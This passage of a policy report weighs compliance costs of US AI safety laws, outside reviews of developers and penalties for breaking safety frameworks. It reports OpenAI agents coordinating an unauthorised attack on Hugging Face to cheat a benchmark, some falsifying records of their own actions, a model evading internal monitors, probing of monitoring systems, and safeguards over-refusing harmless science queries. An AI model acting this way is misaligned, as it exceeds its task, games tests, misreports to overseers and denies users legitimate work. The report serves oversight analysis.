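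*Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025) applied the method to New York's RAISE Act in June 2025, when it was still a bill. The models' estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. One run with Claude, *New York RAISE Act Compliance Analysis*, estimated 2,100 to 2,800 hours for the first year, or $420,000 to $560,000 at $200 an hour. That rate is well above the $43 for compliance officers and $101 for lawyers that California's economists used, so it leaves room for overheads and some outside counsel.

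There is little reason to trust these figures, because Claude had no timesheets from a real developer and could only produce plausible numbers. Its separate items add up to 1,900 to 2,600 hours, less than the total it stated. For later years, the items add up to 800 to 1,115 hours, but the stated total is 1,200 to 1,600. Claude also included 400 to 600 hours for writing a safety protocol, although the large developers already had one.

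Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she complained its obligations were broad and not specific enough. In March 2026 she signed a replacement that is closer to California's law. It requires no yearly audit and no whistleblower program, two items for which Claude had allowed 500 to 650 hours. Claude's remaining items total between 1,400 and 1,950 hours, or $280,000 to $390,000. The final text also lets a developer put the required information in a system card, the document that large developers already publish with a new model. But it also requires work that Claude didn't count, such as a summary every three months of the risks from models the company uses internally.

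Even a large error would hardly matter to a company of Anthropic's size. If an expensive law firm did all 2,800 hours of work at $1,000 an hour, the bill would be $2.8 million, which Anthropic earns in about 22 minutes.

In the exercise, Claude also gave no cost for the 2025 bill's ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, listing it among the "operational risks". The ban could have been the most expensive provision, because stopping a single release could have cost a developer far more than all the paperwork. The final law has no such ban.

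### Three states with nearly the same law

Opponents of state regulation argue that a developer has to pay these costs again in each state. The laws do differ in their reporting deadlines, and Illinois also requires a yearly audit and monthly updates to employees who report a concern. These differences may grow, because New York's regulator can write new rules by itself, while California's law relies on recommendations to the legislature, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

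But most of the work is the same in all three states. Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm that earns money by advising on differences between such laws, says the three laws follow one template, with nearly identical definitions of catastrophic risk. A developer can write one framework for all three states, and a system fast enough for New York's 72-hour incident reports also meets California's longer deadline. If the second and third states each added a fifth of the first state's work, a $560,000 cost would grow to $784,000. Even if it tripled to $1.7 million, it would be small for a company with billions in sales.

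European rules overlap less with the American ones. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine sets of rules, finds that all nine share four core duties: writing a safety framework, publishing it, assessing risks and mitigating them. But the EU applies these duties to smaller models and to more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation, so a developer has to carry out some assessments for Europe that no American state requires.

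### Outside reviews, and why size matters

A third-party compliance review checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, list what it costs the company:

- senior managers' time, to negotiate the terms and prepare the staff
- employees' time, in interviews and in finding documents
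- lawyers' time, to oversee what the reviewers see and to protect confidential material
- the reviewers' fees, which usually rise with the hours they work

They give no amounts. As a rough example, eight reviewers working for ten weeks at $400 an hour would charge about $1.3 million, and 2,000 hours of the developer's own staff time at $200 an hour would add $400,000, for a total of $1.7 million. A review as thorough as a large company's financial audit could cost far more. At the rates given earlier, audit fees for Anthropic would be $7 million to $68 million. Homewood and colleagues suggest ways to save money, such as naming one person to deal with the reviewers and fixing obvious problems in an internal review first.

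Some of these costs are the same whatever the scope of the review, and small companies have less revenue and fewer managers to absorb them. If $400,000 of the bill were fixed, it would equal 8% of revenue for a start-up with $5 million in sales, 0.08% for a company with $500 million, and 0.0006% for Anthropic.

This is the main reason for the $500 million revenue threshold in the state laws. A developer below it that has trained a model above the computing threshold doesn't have to write a safety framework, but it still has to report serious incidents and publish a short report with each new model, with details such as its release date and intended uses. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $560,000 of paperwork and a $1.7 million review would cost about 0.45% of revenue, which is noticeable but unlikely to drive it out of business.

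Revenue is a poor measure of danger, however. The threshold protects small companies, but it would also exempt a laboratory that trained a very capable model with billions from investors and had nothing yet to sell. New York's earlier text would have covered that laboratory because it defined large developers by their computing. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendment replaced that test with one based on revenue.

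### Running the safeguards

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are separate AI models that read what users ask and what Claude answers, and stop exchanges that look dangerous. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on AI chips that surveys such systems, reports Anthropic's finding that the first version added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. In Anthropic's evaluation, that version also cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks, prompts meant to get around a model's safety training, from 86% to 4.4%.

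The next version adds only about 1%, according to Anthropic. A probe that takes little compute checks the model's internal activity in every exchange and passes suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier. But exchanges that the probe misses never reach the classifier.

If Anthropic spends about $23 billion a year, a third of its revenue, on computing to serve its customers, a 1% overhead would cost it about $230 million a year. That is more than twice the $103 million that the main outside monitors spend. A 23.7% overhead would cost $5.4 billion. The 1% figure is an estimate for Claude Opus 4.0, an older model, and the newest models may need more filtering.

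OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes another expense, a system that watches for misbehavior by the model itself whenever customers let it use tools. The company says the system has a "significant compute cost" but gives no figure. It also tightened the isolation of its internal systems and encrypted saved copies of the model, but doesn't say how much either measure cost. Some of this spending may improve safety less than it seems to, since OpenAI found that Astra can sometimes evade its internal monitors when testers ask it to carry out sabotage.

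Safeguards also take up scarce staff. In the month before it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards by moving people from other teams. What those people would otherwise have built was probably worth more to Anthropic than their salaries.

### Legitimate requests that the filters block

The first version of Anthropic's classifiers increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points. The next version refused 0.05% of harmless queries over a month of traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

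When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology queries and sent those users to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. It expected many false positives and accepted them because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. Anthropic also set a wider safety margin than before, so its classifiers block more requests that are probably harmless in order to miss fewer dangerous ones. *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that fewer than 5% of sessions fell back to Opus in Anthropic's early data.

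How much this matters depends on the customer's field. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes independent tests in which the safeguards diverted or blocked harmless questions. Fable's score fell from 93% to 56% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The effect was small on Agents' Last Exam, a test of longer tasks, where Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself and 22.0% overall.

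Stricter filters don't always catch much more. In August, *BioFirewall* (2026) tested how often Claude models refused to assess biological sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 83% of the toxins and 38% of the harmless sequences. Opus 4.8 refused 76% of the toxins but only 7% of the harmless ones. A developer that can move from the first pattern to the second gives up a little caution and recovers most of the blocked customers. (Claude Haiku 4.5 refused nothing in either group, which is convenient for customers and no use as a safeguard.)

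Anthropic hasn't said how much revenue it loses this way. If one session in 20 fell back across all its products, and a tenth of the revenue from those sessions disappeared, it would lose 0.5% of its sales, or $340 million a year. The one-tenth figure is a guess. Anthropic can reduce the loss by vetting customers. Its Cyber Verification Program already gives approved security professionals access to models with less restrictive filters.

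### Delayed and withheld releases

Anthropic chose to block nearly all biology requests to Fable 5 and give other users immediate access, rather than delay the release to improve the biology filter. This suggests that it considered delay worse than blocked requests.

Anthropic made a similar choice about its limits on using Fable for frontier AI development. It used invisible safeguards to ship quickly, according to a company statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Users can probe a safeguard they can see, so it has to be robust, and that takes time. After complaints, Anthropic made the safeguards visible and told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff".

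Releasing a model sooner can be worth a lot of money. Anthropic's revenue of $68 billion a year is about $1.3 billion a week. If a new model would raise sales by 10%, delaying it costs about $130 million in sales a week, or about $570 million a month. The loss of profit is smaller, because the company doesn't have to pay for the computing needed to serve those sales and some customers will buy later. The loss is larger if customers leave for a rival.

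Developers sometimes withhold a model from most customers. Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026, after reports that Mythos could find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. Outsiders can't tell how much revenue Anthropic gave up, or whether it had enough computing power to serve everyone anyway. Governments can also cost developers revenue by restricting who may use a model. CSIS notes that a federal directive in June barred people who weren't US citizens from using Mythos and Fable. The state laws, by contrast, need not delay a release, because a developer may publish the required report on the day the model comes out.

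The table brings together the estimates for a developer of Anthropic's size.

| Cost | Rough amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Paperwork and reporting | $0.3–3 million a year | Language models' guesses, at $200 to $1,000 an hour |
| Outside review | $2 million to tens of millions a year | A worked example and the fees for financial audits |
| Running safeguards, including lost requests | About $570 million a year | Anthropic's overhead and fallback figures, plus assumed computing costs and lost sales |
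| Delayed release | About $130 million for each week | An assumed 10% gain in sales |

Paperwork would remain the smallest of the major costs even if the estimate were wrong by a factor of ten, unless reviews turned out to be very cheap. Which cost is largest is much less certain. On these assumptions, a month's delay costs as much as a year of safeguards, so delay is the largest cost only in a year when a safety rule holds up an important model for more than a month. In other years, the largest cost is running the safeguards. Better data would have to come from the developers, who know how many customers their filters turned away and how long each model waited for its safeguards.

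### Could AI do the compliance work?

*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026), written for the Institute for Law and AI, predicts that AI systems will take over much of the work of complying with safety rules, including running safety tests, compiling reports and corresponding with regulators. To ease the conflict between safety rules and their cost, it proposes an "automatability trigger", which would let a legislature pass a rule now and have it take effect only when software can do most of the compliance work cheaply.

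One proposed example is a law against exporting, without permission, the weights of a model that would raise an untrained person's chance of engineering a pathogen by 50%. The law would take effect a month after the Secretary of Commerce found an automated test that could identify such models. The test would have to wrongly flag no more than 1% of harmless models, miss no more than 1% of dangerous ones, cost no more than $10,000 per model, and be available to every company on fair terms. The numbers are placeholders. The appeal of a trigger like this is that it would limit the cost for every company, whereas a revenue threshold only exempts small ones.

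The accuracy requirement would be very hard to meet. To show with 95% confidence that a test misses fewer than 1% of dangerous models, someone would have to run it on about 300 models known to be dangerous and catch every one. Nobody has such a collection, and researchers can't run the weapon-making experiment that would show which models are dangerous. The Secretary would have to accept weaker evidence or leave the law inactive.

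A trigger would also help most with costs that are already low. AI can draft reports and sort documents, but O'Keefe and Frazier accept that it can't provide physical security, replace human testers where a rule requires them, or shorten a fixed waiting period. Running safeguards is already largely automatic, and Anthropic cut most of the overhead of running them without any such law.

The most serious problem, which O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge, is that dangerous abilities may arrive before the tools that make compliance cheap. In September 2026, OpenAI put Astra at the highest level of cyber capability in its framework, but that summer its investigators had found their own AI agents often unreliable. A law on cyber risks that took effect only once automated investigation was trustworthy would not yet have been in force.

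The idea is better suited to outside reviews, especially the routine work of comparing a company's records with its written promises. Companies near the $500 million threshold would gain most from making these checks cheaper. A legislature could also set a date for the rule to take effect whether or not the software is ready.

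## Do safety frameworks let outsiders see what developers do?

Safety frameworks give outsiders some specific promises to check, but very little evidence of what a company does. In 2026 a few outside researchers got that evidence through inside access at Anthropic and OpenAI, and they learned things they could not have learned from the public documents. But the companies decided what the researchers saw and how much of it they could publish.

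### What the documents make it possible to check

A framework states the thresholds, and the system card for each major model reports test results and describes the safeguards. Anthropic also publishes periodic risk reports, in which it argues that the danger from its current models is low.

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns how much AI speeds up the company's own research. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk from this was low, relying partly on a survey about how people used its models. METR (2026) could review this argument only because Anthropic had published it. In its May review, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support the argument. METR thought the survey had too few participants and its questions were too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk.

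Safety frameworks also save regulators some work. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as the company's legal framework in California and covers the EU's code of practice, so officials in both places can start from the same text.

### Promises that nobody can break

Anthropic promises that its capability and alignment evaluations will be "conducted internally and by external parties as appropriate". Charnock and colleagues quote this clause alongside similar ones from OpenAI, which will work with outside evaluators "when available and feasible", and Google DeepMind, which also uses the words "as appropriate".

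If Anthropic released its next model with no outside testing, it could say that outside testing had not been appropriate this time, and nobody could show that it had broken its commitment. Six months of outside testing would also meet that commitment. A checkable version might promise that two named organizations will each test every new flagship model for at least four weeks before release and then publish their results. A journalist could check this by calling both organizations.

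The EU's code is firmer because it requires signatories to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models. A reasonable argument for looser wording is that testing methods change quickly, so a company that committed in 2023 to one particular test might now be running a useless one. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found phrases like "may consider" attached to the most serious decisions, including whether to pause development, and found that frameworks often didn't make clear who had the final say.

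Several companies also measure their risk against what competitors are doing. If one lowers its standards, the others can follow without any company breaking a promise.

### Scoring the promises and the evidence

SaferAI, a group that works on AI risk management, published that study in December 2025. It judged twelve frameworks against 65 criteria and gave a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 judgments. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

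A company that matched the best existing score on each criterion would get 54% overall, so a typical company could triple its score by copying promises its rivals had already made.

| Area | Median score | Best existing score on each criterion, combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides, who checks) | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards and their monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
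| Analyzing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies could adopt practices from banks and airlines. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. On risk analysis, even the best practices combined would score only 39%, probably because nobody yet knows how to do it well. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept.

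The low totals partly reflect SaferAI's criteria. These came from a scheme that one of the study's authors had previously proposed, based on industries with decades of practice, and a company that managed its risks well in some other way would lose points. The gap between 18% and 54% is more informative than either number because it compares the companies with one another.

SaferAI graded what companies promise, while *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, looked for evidence that companies had kept their promises to the White House. Fifteen companies signed up to eight commitments to the Biden administration in 2023, and Apple became the sixteenth in 2024. The researchers turned the wording of the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024. A company got a point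 if it had published enough to show that it was doing what the indicator described.

The average score was 54%, which matches SaferAI's figure only by coincidence, since that figure measures something else. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, equivalent to 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple lowest with 13%, or four indicators. The weakest area was the security of model weights, where the average across three indicators was 17% and eleven of the sixteen companies earned no points.

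A zero means only that the researchers found no public proof. A company may have excellent security but keep the details private so that attackers can't use them. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and some of the eleven companies do little model development of their own. A point is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Wang and colleagues relied on the companies' own accounts and excluded press reports, leaks and outside analysis. They also couldn't tell whether a company had changed anything because of its promise.

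SaferAI's scores have a different flaw, since they would rank a company that wrote precise promises and ignored them above a careful company with a vague safety framework.

Neither study therefore provides much evidence about what happens inside a company. OpenAI's agents attacked another company eighteen months after Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence. None of the 30 indicators covered how a developer contained agents during its own tests, so OpenAI's high score was not evidence that it did this well, and the attack doesn't prove the score wrong.

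### Three reviews with inside access

In 2026, METR took part in three reviews that went well beyond public documents. They also went beyond remote testing, the lowest level on Brundage and colleagues' assurance scale.

| | Anthropic, March | OpenAI, July–August | Anthropic, August–October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | One METR employee | Two from METR, one from Redwood Research | A small METR team |
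| Time | Three weeks | Six days on site | About 11 weeks |
| Subject | Part of the monitoring and security of internal AI agents | Agents' behavior during one attack | How much AI speeds up research |
| Access | Internal systems and staff | About 1,300 transcripts, 1.2 million message-board entries, nine researchers | Data on unreleased models, computing and staffing; about 15 interviews |
| What the public got | A few paragraphs, then more detail in May | A long report with few redactions | The conclusions, without most of the key evidence |

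**Anthropic's monitoring.** In March, David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's own AI agents (METR, 2026). He found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. None severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's published sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6. Rein also found that models at the time were poor at working out how to evade the monitoring.

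An outside tester would have struggled to do the same work remotely. Charnock and colleagues point out that a company could build a copy of its monitoring system for outsiders, but outsiders couldn't easily verify that it matched the real one, which changes constantly. Rein's 26-page report went to Anthropic, and a redacted version went to only some of his METR colleagues. One person had examined only part of the system, so the exercise revealed little about the rest.

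**The attack on Hugging Face.** In July, OpenAI used a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone, and unintentionally gave many of them impossible tasks. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined a multi-day attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the benchmark scored them, so that they could cheat.

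OpenAI invited outsiders to investigate the agents' attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, established how many agents took part, how they divided the work and what reasons they gave themselves. Most agents realized the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined anyway because they thought it would help the group. The investigators also found that some agents had falsified small parts of the records of their own actions.

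The investigators were originally due to spend two days on site. They began with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI then invited them back twice and supplied about a thousand more, and they substantially revised their report after each visit. If they had stopped after the first two days, they would have seen less than a quarter of the transcripts they eventually used. OpenAI was generous in this respect. Its researchers made time during a busy period, and it provided about $400,000 of free computing for the analysis, equal to 5% of METR's 2024 spending.

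But OpenAI also limited the investigation to seven agreed questions about what the agents did and why. The investigation did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how the behavior arose in training, or whether the planned fixes would help. Someone checking a safety framework would most want to know these things. The Decoder reported METR's view that a full investigation, including root causes, could take weeks or months.

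The investigators delegated much of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues didn't catch it lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had.

METR's longest review, described in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), bears most directly on frameworks because it tested a company's public statement about one of its own thresholds. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and that the company considered it plausible that the true figure was higher.

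METR concluded that Anthropic's public report "overall understates" the acceleration in AI development, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators at OpenAI, read her METR colleagues' findings alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the company had crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes her comment in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

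METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, but Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks. Outsiders can't narrow the range because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make it harder for others to check METR's work. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. The second reason is serious, since faster development everywhere is the danger METR was measuring. Withholding the details also means that the public has to take METR's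 word for a conclusion METR itself is unsure about.

More than two companies have given this kind of access. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a joint risk report for which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta let METR use their most capable internal models.

### The developer sets the terms

After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised "employee-like access" on 12 September. On 16 November, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its first four assessors.

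Transluce, a non-profit research lab, published the terms of its pilot with OpenAI in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. For six weeks from early December, its staff will work at OpenAI with a handful of models, including at least one that the company uses only internally. They will examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behavior. OpenAI must approve each member of the team, decides on any request for more access, and may ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, but OpenAI's board-level safety committee will receive the full report. Transluce says this arrangement is not comparable to employee-like access.

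Apollo Research will have four months for its assessment, but OpenAI chooses which employees it may talk to. If any other employee approaches Apollo's staff, the staff must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx said that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. She argued that interviews matter because employees reveal an investigator's blind spots.

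OpenAI responds that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. It also told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Assessors may see far more than a remote tester does. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that their access may include source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on their task.

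Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher, objecting that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over much of what the assessors examine. (The magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI.) Charnock and colleagues propose reversing the default, so that evaluators get whatever they ask for unless the developer gives them a specific reason for refusing. Developers could still protect trade secrets under this arrangement.

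Some secrecy is justified because people who work inside a developer overhear information that could help a competitor or a thief. Other industries manage this risk with secure rooms, company-owned laptops and cooling-off periods. Senior American bank examiners, for example, must wait a year before taking a paid job at certain banks they have supervised.

Legal exposure is harder to manage. After a data breach at Capital One, a court ordered the bank to hand over its consultant's forensic report. An AI developer that invites evaluators in could likewise create evidence against itself. As long as assessments are voluntary, a rival can avoid this risk by refusing them, so the law can put the more open company at a disadvantage.

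### Whether employees feel free to talk

At both Anthropic and OpenAI, METR depended on staff to explain how systems worked and how the data had been produced. In its *Raising Concerns Policy* (January 2026), OpenAI promises to protect employees who raise concerns in good faith. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive one published by a frontier developer, at a time when xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published none.

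Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on the incident.

In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He added that talking to METR was his job. Balesni wrote that the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organizations, and he denied ever sharing its intellectual property. Wang said the company's stated reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said she had once needed that access for work and hadn't been able to get the IT department to remove it. All three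 thought the stated reasons were pretexts.

OpenAI denies this. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company told NPR that the three had violated its policies more than once and had mishandled information beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. METR declined to comment. In a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI's research leaders wrote that their investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described, and that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI generally keeps personnel matters private and has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell which account is right.

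The effect on other employees may not depend on who is right. Someone who saw METR's main contact escorted out of the building, and who doesn't know exactly what he did, has reason to tell the next evaluator less. The three asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz considers this request an early test of the company's intentions. The November list of approved employees makes the rules clearer, but it also makes evaluators less likely to hear from someone the company didn't expect to have anything to say.

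### Is partial disclosure better than none?

The case for imperfect documents is that they make expensive inspection more efficient. A company writes a framework once, and every regulator, evaluator and journalist can read it at almost no cost and compare it with last year's version to see which promises have weakened. An evaluator with only three weeks can start from the claims in a risk report, as Rein did, instead of first working out what the company believes about its own safety.

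The argument against relying on safety frameworks is that people may mistake a document for the conduct it describes. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can make a company appear to have acted when it has changed nothing. A true but partial statement can also mislead. Anthropic's public August report would have left readers more certain than the company was that its research had not yet doubled in speed.

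In the invented example from the beginning, the lowest total cost was about $52 million, with $32 million spent on monitoring and $20 million in remaining loss. If good disclosure makes monitoring twice as effective, so that 10 replaces 20 in the formula's exponent, the best level of spending falls to $23 million and the remaining loss to $10 million, for a total of $33 million.

If the disclosure is worthless but the government believes in it and cuts its monitoring spending to 23 anyway, the loss rises to about 32 and the total to 55. In this example, trusting good disclosure lowers the total by 19, while trusting worthless disclosure raises it by between 2 and 3, so trust would lower the total on average even if the disclosure had only a one in eight chance of being good. This holds only if the government keeps monitoring. If it treats the documents as a substitute and spends nothing on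 monitoring, the loss is the full 100.

So far, the inside reviews seem to have made people more worried. NPR reported that METR's November findings about Anthropic prompted alarm in the field and calls for new regulation. Those findings came from an outsider with access to private data, so the reaction is weak evidence about what frameworks and risk reports do by themselves.

Readers are most likely to be falsely confident when they don't know what a company has left out, but this problem is fairly easy to fix. METR now begins its reports by stating whether the developer removed anything important to its conclusions. Transluce goes further and will publish a list of what it asked OpenAI for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its findings.

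## Does breaking a safety framework cost the developer anything?

Breaking or weakening a safety framework has so far cost developers little that outsiders can measure, and no developer is known to have paid a fine for it. The largest fines in the new US state laws equal about 23 minutes of Anthropic's revenue. A developer that has sold shares to the public could have to pay its investors far more, but only if they had lost money themselves.

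### When a promise is backed

For a company that cares only about money, a promise works as a bond if

p × F + T > G

where p is the chance that someone detects and proves the breach, F is the penalty, T is the expected cost of lost trust, and G is the gain from breaking the promise.

Suppose a developer has promised not to release a model until its safeguards are ready, and the safeguards are a week late. On the earlier assumptions, a week's delay costs a company of Anthropic's size about $130 million in sales. If a third of that is profit, the gain from breaking the promise, G, is about $43 million. With a 50% chance of detection and a $3 million fine, the expected fine is $1.5 million, so the developer keeps its promise only if it expects breaking it to cost at least about $42 million in lost trust. If the breach caused no loss of trust, deterring it would take a fine of about $87 million.

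Loose wording, such as a promise of outside testing "as appropriate", brings p close to zero. A developer can also avoid a breach by revising the promise before acting against it.

Anthropic dropped its promise to define its level 4 standard before training a level 3 model. When it released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections in May 2025, it had published general thresholds for level 4, but not the "warning sign evaluations" it had also promised. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Anthropic's main list of changes omitted the promise's removal, but a marked-up PDF linked from the same page showed it. No law at the time required the company to keep its framework, so it faced no legal penalty, only whatever damage one critical article could do.

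### Reputation with investors, customers and staff

Anthropic's stock-market debut in November 2026 was a rough test of whether investors punish a developer for retreating from its safety commitments. In February, the company had dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. On 18 November, the day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety published a statement accusing it of using its reputation for safety to win people's trust while backing away from earlier commitments. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* lists Oliver Hart, who shared the Nobel prize in economics for his work on contracts, as a signatory.

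Investors bought Anthropic's shares even though it had not kept its pledge. *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026) reports that the company sold the shares at $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78, and that they closed 17% higher on the first day. Nobody knows what they would have sold for if Anthropic had kept its pledge. The price might even have been lower, since a promise to stop work while rivals continue is a liability to shareholders.

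Customers can give a developer reasons both to keep its safety promises and to break them. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts, so the company sees public trouble as a risk to sales. But Dario Amodei wrote, in a reply to a critic that Mowshowitz reproduces, that competitors sometimes win business by advertising looser biology filters than Anthropic's, which suggests that a developer can also lose customers by keeping its promises.

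Amodei also listed steps that he said had cost the company money. Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but didn't make them generally available until June, and he thinks the delay gave up much of a several-month lead. That is decent evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up money for safety. But the money is gone whether or not Anthropic keeps its next promise, so it doesn't work like a bond, which the company would lose only if it broke the promise.

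Anthropic may have more to lose from employees leaving. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* puts its staff at about 5,300 and its yearly revenue at $6.6 million per employee. If a broken promise drove away 1% of the staff and the company lost the average revenue for each, it would lose about $350 million a year. The loss could be much lower, because Anthropic can hire replacements, or higher, if the people who left were its best researchers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* reports that one researcher, Jacob Coxon, quit in September and was protesting outside the headquarters on the day of the debut. The share sale gives thousands of employees a personal interest in releasing models on time, but it also makes many of them rich enough to resign.

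### Fines for breaking a framework, or lying about it

Since January 2026, California's attorney general has been able to seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that doesn't comply with its own framework. According to the law firm Hunton, Illinois bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. The state also bars large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. California has nearly the same bans, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

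Under a purely voluntary framework, a developer could skip a promised test and announce that everything had gone to plan. These bans make that announcement a separate violation, and a lie is often easier to prove than poor judgment about risk.

The fines are small, however. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of $17 billion, the company takes in about $128,000 a minute.

| Law | Largest fine | Time Anthropic needs to earn it |
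|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 8 minutes |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 8 minutes, then 23 |
| Illinois, SB 315 (main duties from 2028) | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 8 minutes, then 23 |
| EU AI Act | 3% of the previous year's worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is more | About 18 hours |

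New York's legislature originally passed fines of $10 million and $30 million, but an amendment cut them by 90%. Even $30 million would have been less than four hours of revenue. Only the European fine rises with the company's revenue. Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025, so the most it could owe for a breach in 2026 is about $138 million. With a 50% chance of detection, the expected fine would outweigh the profit from avoiding a delay of about a week and a half. The maximum should pass $1 billion next year, because Anthropic's revenue was $35 billion in the twelve months to September.

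A $1 million case can still hurt a company by exposing internal information. Once a state sues, it can demand emails and test results and question managers under oath. Investors can then use whatever becomes public in their own suits, and an insurer or a large customer can use it to renegotiate. In the formula, a small F can lead to a large T. Less becomes public if the developer settles early or persuades the judge to keep the documents sealed. In Illinois, only the attorney general can enforce the law, so whether any of this happens depends on one elected official's priorities and budget.

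### California's suit against OpenAI

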